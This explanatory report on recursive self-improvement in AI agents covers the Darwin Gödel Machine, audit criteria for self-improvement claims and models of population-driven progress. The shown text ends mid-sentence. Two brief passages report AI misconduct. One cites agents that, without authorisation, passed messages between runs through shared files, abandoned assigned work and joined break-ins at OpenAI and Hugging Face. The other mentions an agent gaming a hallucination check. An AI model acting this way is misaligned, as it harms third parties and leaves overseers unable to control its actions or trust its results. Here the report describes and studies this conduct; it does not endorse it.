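# Could AI agents that share experience and evolve in populations accelerate into recursive self-improvement?

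## What counts as recursive self-improvement in AI agents?

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system improves itself, or builds an improved successor, and the new system is then better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s. It has become a practical research topic because some AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) can now edit their own code, test the edited versions and keep the ones that work. Whether such gains could lead to further gains depends on what improves. An agent can become much better at its tasks without becoming any better at improving agents, but in everyday use the term covers both kinds of improvement.

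### The model and the scaffold

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair, A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)). θ represents the parameters of the foundation model, the trained neural network that the agent calls to reason and write code. Σ represents the scaffold (some engineers call it the harness), the ordinary software around the model: its prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that determines what happens next. A foundation model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to select the text the model receives, turn the model's output into actions, and store whatever should be kept for the next task.

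*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improved because its scaffold changed, while its model's parameters stayed fixed. The agent began with an editing tool that could only display or replace a whole file, so to correct one line in a thousand-line file, the model had to read and rewrite all thousand lines. During the experiment, the agent's descendants rewrote the tool so that it could display a chosen range of lines and replace one string of text with another.

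Ren and colleagues count changes to either the model or the scaffold as self-improvement. Training the model is slow and expensive, but its effects are stable and apply across many tasks. Scaffold changes are quick and easy to undo, but they depend more on the setting they were made for. Either kind of change has to last to count as self-improvement. An agent that fixes a bug in its own answer but starts the next task unchanged has not improved itself.

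### From Good's argument to tested self-modification

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

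If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can presumably design a machine better than itself. But repeated improvement does not guarantee an explosion. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, improvement never stops, yet the total gain never exceeds twice the first. For an explosion, machines must also get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, and whether they would is an empirical question.

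Good described a possibility and left the mechanism open. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specified one. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program with two initial parts: a problem solver, which acts in the world and collects reward, and a proof searcher. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, typically the reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

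u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The proof searcher generates pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that carrying out the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code unchanged would allow the search for a better rewrite to continue, so the proof must also show that rewriting now yields higher utility than waiting. For that reason, Schmidhuber could call each accepted change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

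The guarantee also rules out some useful improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore skip every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power, and a real machine must also skip those it cannot prove in the time and memory it has. The second limit is severe for agents built on language models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help, or it may confuse the agent because it was tuned for a different setup. The outcome depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and nobody knows how to describe that dependence in axioms.

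Self-modifying agents can improve by trial and error. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changes its own code, then runs the new agent on a set of programming problems and checks the score. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could already edit and test its own problem-solving rules, although Ren and colleagues recount that it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and prune the bad ones. Foundation models make the search more efficient because they can propose plausible edits in readable code, while earlier systems had to search through low-level instructions or raw network weights.

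Schmidhuber's theorem covers everything a rewrite would do to future reward, including its effect on later rewrites, but a benchmark test covers only the tasks an agent solved today. To bridge this gap, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that modifying an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding should also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible for writing the change, but less obvious for reading the logs of past failures and deciding which change is worth making.

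### Archives, populations and open-ended search

A procedure that tests each new version and always builds on the best one so far can get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no single edit improves although much better versions exist a few edits away. Suppose an agent gains a tool for recording its failed attempts. At first the records crowd its prompt and lower its score, so a procedure that keeps only the best version discards the agent. Three edits later, a descendant that could summarise those records might have been the best agent.

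An archive of earlier agent versions guards against this. The search picks new parents from the archive, and the agents in it at any one time form the population. Weak or odd versions stay available, and researchers call the useful ones stepping stones. Open-ended search keeps new and different candidates, not only the best one, because they may lead to later advances. Hughes and colleagues, whose 2024 definition Zhang and colleagues cite, use a stricter standard. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Random noise doesn't qualify because there is nothing in it to learn, and a clock doesn't qualify because it soon stops being novel.

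A search for better agents is recursive only if it also changes the *improver*, meaning whatever proposes the changes, whether an agent or a fixed procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent proposes changes to itself, so the improver changes along with the agent. In an earlier system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems, one fixed "meta-agent" writes every new agent, so the improver would stay the same even if the archive grew to thousands of diverse agents.

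### Five claims and the evidence for each

Reports of self-improving agents tend to treat several different claims as one. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) separate five of these claims and state what each requires. They use "audit" to mean an evaluation that was not used to guide the search. An audit uses held-out tasks, which are test tasks never used to choose which changes to keep, and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the one that guided the search.

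| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The final agent is better than the initial one | An audit of both agents with the same evaluation budget | A higher score on the tasks that steered the search; a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over the rounds | An audited score for each retained version, on a fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each round; one audit at the end |
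| Repeatability | The loop succeeds again when rerun | At least two independent runs of the whole loop, audited, with the spread between them | Several evaluations of a single evolved agent |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers start from the same agent with the same budget, and an audit compares their successors | A better final agent; an improver that is merely editable |
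| Compounding | Improver gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few good rounds |

Held-out tasks are needed because a self-improvement loop can report gains that come only from noise. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps a change whenever its score beats the current best. Chen and colleagues show that, if the noise in each score is independent, the loop will accept about four of these useless changes on average. If the noise is also normally distributed, the reported gain will average 2.5 standard deviations. For an agent with a one-in-five chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the standard deviation is 4 points, so the loop would report a gain of about 10 points. The expected gain on an unbiased audit would be zero. Real loops reuse the same tasks, which correlates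 the errors and changes the size of the reported gain.

A loop can work even if its improver never changes. In a hypothetical example, an agent starts by solving 20 of 100 held-out tasks. The improver is a script that a person wrote once. Each round, it asks the same frozen model to read the agent's failures and propose a repair. Each repair lets the agent solve five more tasks, so it solves 60 after eight rounds. Two reruns from the beginning end at 58 and 61. The claims of product, accumulation and repeatability all hold, because the final agent is better, the gains accumulated, and the loop succeeded every time.

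A swap test on the same loop gives a different result. The original agent, which solves 20 tasks, goes to the improver from the start of the run, and an identical copy goes to the improver from round eight, with the same budget. Both improvers are the same script, so each produces an agent that solves about 25 tasks, and the improver gain is zero. If the later improver had produced an agent that solved 32 tasks, the improver gain would have been about seven tasks.

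Compounding requires more than improver gain, because each improver must beat the previous one by a growing margin. If the improvers from four successive rounds help the same starting agent solve 5, 6, 8 and 12 more tasks, the margins grow from one to two to four, which is compounding. If they help it solve 5, 8, 10 and 11 more, each improver is still better than the last, but the margins shrink from three to two to one, so there is improver gain without compounding.

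The shape of the learning curve alone cannot show whether the improver is getting better, so the swap test is needed. Chen and colleagues explain that in an ordinary run each improver works only on the agent of its own generation, so improver and agent change together and nobody can tell which of them caused a larger gain. In their example, two agents both score zero, but any improver adds 0.1 to the first agent's score and 0.8 to the second's. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver on the second, the gains differ by 0.7 even though the improvers are equally good. An improver may also get better while the gains shrink, because the agent is already close to a perfect score.

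A common substitute is to run the whole loop twice, once with the improver free to change and once with it frozen. This is a useful test of whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a run. But the two runs soon reach different agents, and any advantage may come from those agents. The claims also cannot be ranked so that each implies those below it. A later improver can beat an earlier one in a swap test even if the run that produced it made no overall progress, and a loop can give consistent results when rerun without improving in every round.

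### Weaker and stronger senses of the term

Laboratories define recursive self-improvement differently. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply the term whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work with full autonomy. The broader definition includes work that has been under way for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the autonomous form, in which AI designs the next version of itself, and then the version after that. Elon Musk's description of his company xAI falls somewhere between the two. He said in March 2026 that each Grok model builds the next, but that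 the process was not yet fully automated.

Recursive self-improvement can be defined by autonomy, but researchers more often define it by whether a system gets better at making improvements. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet passed peer review, describe the goal as turning gains in a system into a stronger capacity for later gains, and add that repeated optimisation alone does not establish it. In another survey, Ye and colleagues distinguish refinement within a task, lasting self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement, which also requires a better capacity to improve further. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. They call their own system or loop recursive self-improvement in 90 of the 114 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, though the developers of Frontis-MA1 say their system does not achieve it yet.

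From here on, recursive self-improvement means improvement in which each system is better than the last at producing its successor. This is the table's improver gain, repeated from one generation to the next. The fixed script that took an agent from 20 tasks to 60 does not qualify, because the script itself did not improve. The definition does not require compounding, since a chain of ever better improvers can still level off. An explosion of the kind Good described would also need the gains to keep up. People can still be involved under this definition. When engineers and a model build the next model together, they are jointly the improver, and a fair swap test of the model's contribution would have to hold the engineers constant.

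## Why might shared experience and evolving populations compound?

An agent that edits itself learns from its own attempts. If many agents work in parallel and pass on what they find, each can also learn from the others' attempts. Several researchers expect gains of this kind to feed on themselves, but they defend different parts of the case. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents can record what they learn in a form that outlasts the task.
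2. Other agents can use the record at almost no cost.
3. A varied population keeps several lines of descent going, and finds improvements that a single line would miss.
4. The findings make agents better at finding more.
5. This help outweighs the rising difficulty of each further finding.

If all five claims are true, improvement accelerates. Engineers can already build agents that record and copy what they learn, within limits, and search experiments in simple settings support the claim about varied populations. The other two claims are conjectures. One is that the findings make agents better at finding more, and the other is that this help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding more. Without those two effects, a fixed number of agents can progress faster by sharing, but their progress will not accelerate.

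### Recording and copying what agents learn

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explains why digital systems can share knowledge more directly than people can. A pupil cannot copy the connections in a teacher's brain and has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which is slow. Identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn directly. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, should change. All the copies then apply the average change. For example, if two copies calculate that a weight should rise by 0.2 and 0.4, both raise it by 0.3. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

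Averaging works because a given weight has the same function in every copy of the model. But averaging changes the model, so agents built around a frozen model cannot use it and exchange files instead. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents share code changes and logs of failed tasks. An agent can copy another's code exactly and with almost no effort, while written lessons lose more information when they are shared.

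The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares written lessons to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to play from. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone this way. Patel had the same problem with Claude Code, a coding agent that compresses long sessions into summaries. It would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work better in software than in other fields, since much of the work there is already text.

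Patel still thinks pooled experience could be enormously powerful once models can keep learning on the job (continual learning). Copies of one model would work in many jobs and combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent even without further improvements to its algorithms. But in June 2025 he gave only even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does.

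Some people expect automated researchers to solve continual learning first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel found it very implausible that a million copies of a researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He is right that numbers alone may not make up for a missing ability, but the researchers could still succeed without it, since people have often built machines that can do things people cannot.

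Large groups of agents already share what they find. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, cites OpenAI's report that roughly 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours while producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper also describes how OpenAI's agents, without authorisation, used shared files as message boards across hundreds of separate training and evaluation runs, leaving findings and tasks for later runs. Agents that followed these notes abandoned their assigned work and joined collective projects, which led to break-ins at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A shared record can therefore spread unwanted goals as well as useful methods.

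Using a record also takes more work than copying it, because an agent has to find the relevant entry and read it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Sunehag adds that coordination itself takes work. A group may outperform each of its members, yet need more total computation than one system that had all their resources.

### Why a varied population might find more

In *AI-GAs*, computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed building general AI with an "AI-generating algorithm". Engineers would build an algorithm that learns to produce the whole system, including the tasks it trains on, instead of designing each component and fitting the components together. Clune thinks this can work mainly because it has worked once before, when Darwinian evolution began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind. But he acknowledges that evolution needed an unfathomable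 amount of computation, so the precedent doesn't establish that anyone could get enough computation to repeat such a process, even though it shows the process is possible.

Clune argues that a search with an ambitious goal needs variety because nobody can tell in advance which steps lead there. Engineers rewarded for heating food slightly faster each year would probably never have invented the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. An archive keeps steps that seem unpromising available. Clune also wants solutions to move between problems. One family of algorithms keeps the best candidate for each of many niches, and a variant bred for one niche can replace the candidate in another if it does better there.

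Clune and his colleagues tested this in a system called POET, which trained simulated walking robots on a growing set of obstacle courses and sometimes copied robots from one course to another. In many cases, the robot on a course had stopped improving, and performance rose much higher after a robot from another course replaced it. Because the robots had adapted to different courses, a new arrival could bring skills the previous one lacked. If every agent adopted every finding immediately, the agents would become more alike and have less to exchange. A population therefore has to spread good ideas while staying varied enough to produce new ones.

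Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, go further and argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. They doubt that training on a fixed dataset can achieve this, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the data will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. Novelty and learnability, the two conditions in their definition, both concern an observer who has seen a system's first t products and tries to predict product T. If ℓ(t, T) is the prediction error, the conditions are:

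- Novelty: for any fixed t, some later product always has a higher expected error than the ones before it.
- Learnability: for any fixed T, the expected error falls as the observer sees more of the earlier products.

Neither condition requires a minimum speed. A system that produced one surprising but learnable invention every century would meet both, so even an open-ended population might never accelerate.

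The systems built so far have also run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, stopped producing much that was new after about a month. Its tasks were too simple and its neural network too small to sustain more. They expect POET to level off too, once its robots can cross every kind of terrain its simulator can generate.

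### Do findings help agents find more?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give a reason why learning from experience might compound. Strong models have nearly used up the human-written data that can still improve them, and a model will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. But an agent that learns from its own experience gathers better data as it improves, because it can reach situations and solve problems that it couldn't before.

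Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step. Better proofs helped it learn to find further proofs, which supports part of the argument for compounding. But human researchers designed the learning algorithm, so AlphaProof improved at mathematics without improving the procedure that trained it. It also relied on software that could check proofs quickly and reliably. For other fields, Silver and Sutton suggest learning from measured outcomes such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate, which may take months to arrive.

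Clune reports a more direct test. Novelty search rewards new behaviour and ignores performance. Researchers found that it produced more compact neural networks than ordinary search did, and that small changes to these networks produced more varied behaviour. Both are signs that a network should be easier to improve. But when Clune and his colleagues gave such networks a new task, the networks adapted no faster. Clune calls for more research because these were small networks in simple worlds, though the experiment shows that a varied search does not automatically produce agents that are easier to improve.

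### Ten branches looking for tools

Sharing can give each branch of a population more tools even if no branch gets faster at finding them. Suppose that ten branches each find one useful tool per round, for five rounds. A branch that shares nothing ends with 5 tools. If the branches pool their findings, each can use up to 50, less any duplicates. The number of duplicates depends partly on when they share. If there are 100 tools in all, each equally easy to find, ten isolated branches will find about 40 different ones between them. If they share after every round and never search for a tool they already have, they will find about 47.

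With pooling, the number of tools each branch can use grows by almost ten per round instead of one. Apart from duplicates, that rate stays the same from round one to round five, and adding more branches would only give a higher constant rate.

For progress to accelerate, the tools have to help find other tools. Many will not. A parser for one obscure file format helps only with tasks that use the format, whereas a better editing tool may help an agent make every later change to its own code. Suppose that, on balance, every ten tools in the pool raise each branch's rate of discovery by a tenth of its original level. Alternatively, suppose that the branches find the easy tools first, so that every ten tools lower the rate by a tenth even after counting any help they give. Ignoring duplicates, the number of new tools in each round would be:

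| Round | One isolated branch, constant rate | Pool, constant rate | Pool, tools help find tools | Pool, difficulty wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 13.3 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Total | 5 | 50 | 61.1 | 41.0 |

When tools help find more tools, sharing makes this feedback much stronger. By round five, each pooled branch finds about 1.5 tools per round, 46% more than the 1 it found in round one, while an isolated branch, with only four tools to draw on, finds 4% more. But when rising difficulty outweighs the help from existing tools, the pooled branches slow down every round, even though they share everything they find.

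### Human populations as a precedent

The human mind evolved long before most human technology, so much of our progress must have come from people learning from each other. Clune hopes that populations of artificial agents might develop a similar "cultural ratchet", a growing stock of knowledge that each new agent can learn from. Economists and anthropologists have modeled how people built up such knowledge.

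The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models a loop in which people produce ideas and ideas support more people. With technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, total output is

Y = A · p^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore produces more people and leaves each of them no richer. He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An idea costs the same to discover however many people end up using it, so a larger population improves its technology faster:

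growth rate of A = g · p

Here g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

growth rate of p = g · p / (1 − α)

In Kremer's model, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the last, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, and the population would become infinite within 2,000 years. No real population can grow to infinity, so the model has to fail at some point.

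Kremer's data fit the model well until recently. Between 1800 and 1960, the world's population grew 3.4-fold, from 900 million to about 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose 3.5-fold, from 0.58% to 2%. The growth rate then fell even though the population was still rising. Kremer explains that incomes eventually rise too fast for population to catch up, and that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. The loop weakened because new ideas no longer increased the population as much.

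Kremer took his oldest population figures from Edward Deevey, who, as Robin Hanson (2000) points out, never published them in a peer-reviewed journal and cited no sources for them. Kremer's comparison of separate societies is less affected by this problem. He found that among societies with no technological contact, those that began with more people later had faster technological change and population growth.

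More people do not always mean more invention. Kremer notes that research productivity has been low in some populous countries, such as China and India, and suggests that productivity may depend on income. The loop can also take a long time to start. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technological progress was extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years anatomically modern humans have existed, and many foraging societies still used stone-age techniques when they met the modern world. Kremer's model does predict slow progress in small populations, but this history also shows that intelligent beings who can learn from each other may go tens of thousands of years without much acceleration.

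To apply the model to AI, we need to know where the acceleration comes from. The economist Charles Jones thought it was arbitrary to assume that each idea improves technology by a constant percentage. Kremer therefore tried an extreme version of Jones's alternative, in which each idea adds a fixed amount, however much people already know. Population growth still accelerates, with the growth rate roughly proportional to p^(2/3), because ideas feed more people and more people have more ideas. With a constant population, the same version would give steady progress, like the ten branches with a constant rate.

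Computers limit the number of AI agents as food limits the number of people, and most improvements to an agent do not create more computers. An improvement could still increase the population if it let the same hardware run twice as many agents, or if it earned profits that paid for more hardware. Otherwise, the agents can accelerate only by becoming better at discovery. Sunehag notes that progress can speed up in calendar time because more contributors join and share their results, even while each comparable advance takes more work. He would call it recursive self-improvement only if each successor could make comparable improvements with less work than its predecessor.

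The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled a different benefit of large groups in 2004. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of N people. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or insight. The average change in skill per generation is

b · (ln N + 0.58) − a

where a is how far a typical copy falls short and b reflects how much the copies vary. In a small group, copying errors destroy skills faster than lucky improvements replace them. If a is six times b, for example, a group of fewer than about 230 people loses skill over time. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and other complex equipment after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed, and some comparisons of foraging peoples find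 that climate predicts the complexity of their tools better than population does.

The two models differ greatly on how much a larger population helps. In Kremer's simple model, doubling the population doubles the rate of progress, because people invent different things and the inventions add up. In Henrich's model, doubling the group adds only a fixed amount to the gain in skill, because everyone attempts the same thing and only the best result counts. A population of agents that pools different tools resembles Kremer's case, while one that tries many versions of a single agent and builds on the highest scorer is closer to Henrich's. In the latter, exact copying of code would protect even a small population from losing skills, but a thousand agents might progress only slightly faster than a hundred.

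### Has AI already inherited the gains from culture?

Human culture may have been a one-time gain. Before people had language, most of what anyone learned died with them. Once people could teach each other in detail, knowledge built up over generations and progress became much faster than genetic evolution alone had allowed. But a species can go from passing on very little to passing on a great deal only once. Language models start with the benefits of that change because they train on so much of what people have written. Agents that share lessons would add to a culture they already have, so we should not expect sharing alone to produce a second speedup of the same size.

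That is a good objection to treating the human leap as a forecast for AI, but it is weaker evidence that sharing between AI systems will stop at the human level. Language conveys only part of what an expert knows, and much skill and intuition is lost when the expert dies. But copying a trained model preserves everything it has learned, and averaging weight changes can combine the experience of thousands of copies. Silver and Sutton add that inherited knowledge has limits, since undiscovered theorems and technologies are not in any training data.

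Agents with a frozen model get only some of these advantages. They cannot merge what they have learned into the model's weights, so they write lessons down and, like people, lose much of the skill that they don't put into writing. They can do better than people with code, because an agent can run a tool another agent wrote without learning how to make it.

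## How do archive-based agents rewrite themselves, and how much do they gain?

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies two premises of the argument for compounding. Its agents store what they learn in their own code, and its archive maintains many lines of descent. Zhang and colleagues started it in 2025 with one deliberately simple coding agent that had only a command shell and a whole-file editor. After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50% of the programming tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent.

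The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects on GitHub. An agent receives the project's code and a report or request, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes tests the agent has not seen. Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM on Polyglot, whose tasks cover six programming languages and mostly involve writing a solution from scratch in one file. They used frozen models throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes to the agents' code and worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini worked on the Polyglot tasks.

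### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A cycle begins when DGM picks a parent from the archive. The rule favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks, and has n children that can still edit code, gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second factor falls with each working child. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Suppose the archive holds only two agents:

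| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 46% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 54% |

Before agent A has any children, its chance of being picked as a parent is 81%. Once it has four, the weaker but unexplored agent B is slightly more likely to be picked. DGM can pick any agent that hasn't reached a perfect score.

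A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then decides what to change. It reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code, its attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. It lists possible improvements, chooses one that should help with any project, and writes it up as a feature request. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental reason why an agent could not do the diagnosis itself. But in these experiments the agents made only the changes to themselves that o1 had chosen, so an important part of the improvement process stayed fixed.

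The parent then treats the feature request as an ordinary programming job in which the project happens to be its own code. The edited copy is the child. DGM tests it in stages, because testing is expensive:

1. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all.
2. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
3. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.

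One round of 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing all 80 children on 200 tasks would have cost more than $90,000, about four times the cost of the whole run. Polyglot tests cost about $5 for 60 tasks and stopped after the second stage.

A child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. DGM discards the other children and repeats the cycle with the slightly larger archive. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 children joined the archive.

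### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

Besides building a finer editing tool, DGM's agents learned to generate several candidate fixes and have a model choose the best, to take earlier attempts into account, and to summarise a long conversation before it overflowed the model's input. They also learned to try again when a fix was empty or changed only the tests. How an agent implemented an idea mattered as much as the idea. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that two agents in the SWE-bench archive both set out to build a finer editing tool, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

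Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Later agents built on these ancestors and outscored every earlier agent.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but scored below the best closed systems. On Polyglot, the best score on the tasks used in the search rose from 14% to 38%. That was well above the score of Aider, a coding agent whose developer had tested it on Polyglot for over a year.

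Sampling noise cannot explain a rise from 20% to 50%, because the standard deviation is only about 3.5 points for an agent that solves half of 200 tasks. But DGM reported the best of 41 working agents and scored them on tasks that had guided the search, so the final score is probably somewhat too high. The Polyglot results show roughly how large this effect can be. The best agent's score fell from 38% to 30.7% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the full benchmark, while the initial agent's score barely moved, from 14.0% to 14.2%. That cuts the gain from 24 points to 16.5. The full benchmark includes the tasks used in the search, so even the lower figure is not fully held-out.

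The DGM's scores are now out of date. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified before its scaffold had evolved at all. The best agent from the DGM's two weeks of evolution scored lower. The DGM results are still useful for showing how much the scaffold added to a given model and which parts of the procedure were responsible.

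### Which parts of the procedure mattered?

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of DGM with one part removed at a time. In one version, the initial agent made every change, so the improver never got better at editing. Another had no archive and always built on its latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always built on the highest-scoring agent.

| Version | Who edits the code | Which agent they edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
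|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The chosen agent | Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer only | The chosen agent | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | The initial agent | Any in the archive, by weight | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest agent | The latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, DGM gained almost nothing, because one bad change made every later change harder. Letting the search return to its best agent recovered most of the lost gain, raising the SWE-bench score from 23% to 39.7%. Letting it also build on weaker agents added another 10 points, which is the clearest support in these experiments for the idea that unpromising versions can lead to better ones.

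With a fixed improver, scores rose early and then levelled off. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% for full DGM. Both differences suggest that the evolved agents had become better at editing agents. However, the two runs soon had different agents to edit, so the comparison did not isolate editing skill. Full DGM also cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the fixed-improver and no-archive versions cost about $10,000 each. More spending might not have helped a search that had already stalled, but the experiment cannot rule out that it would have.

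The reliability of these gaps also depends on how much results vary between runs of the whole search. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A 10-point lead over the fixed improver is large compared with that variation, but how much the fixed improver's own results vary is unknown. The SWE-bench comparison uses only one run of each version.

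### Do the improvements carry over?

If an agent has merely adapted to the tasks it evolved on, its advantage should shrink when the tasks or the model change. Zhang and colleagues tried both, comparing the initial agent with the evolved one each time:

| Agent evolved on | What changed | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | New benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | New benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
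| SWE-bench | New model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | New model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | New model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | New model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first row is the best evidence that DGM produced a better coding agent, because that agent evolved without Polyglot and still did almost as well on it as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself. This also eases the worry that the agents benefited from leaked answers. During the diagnosis step, o1 saw the hidden SWE-bench tests and could have passed hints about the answers into the agents' code, but such hints would have been useless on another benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the code by hand, although in a separate experiment an agent did game a check for hallucinations.

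The evolved scaffold doubled o3-mini's score on Polyglot, but it helped the two Claude models solve only about three more of the 225 tasks. These transfer results are much weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the improvements are general. Much of the Polyglot gain probably came from working around o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench with the initial scaffold, but the evolved scaffold tripled its score. A crude scaffold can evidently prevent a model from using most of its ability, so the gain from evolution depends heavily on how poorly the initial scaffold suited the model.

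### The Self-Improving Coding Agent always builds on its best version

At about the same time, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built a similar system, SICA, without open-ended search (*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, 2025). SICA stores its earlier versions and their results, and the agent can study them when looking for something to improve, but the best version so far always makes the next change. That version also chooses the change itself, whereas DGM leaves the choice to a separate model.

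SICA started with a more elaborate agent than DGM did. A main agent could hand work to sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning, and a separate model checked on them every 30 seconds and could warn or stop any that got stuck. "Best" also took in speed and price as well as accuracy. For each problem, Robeyns and colleagues calculated

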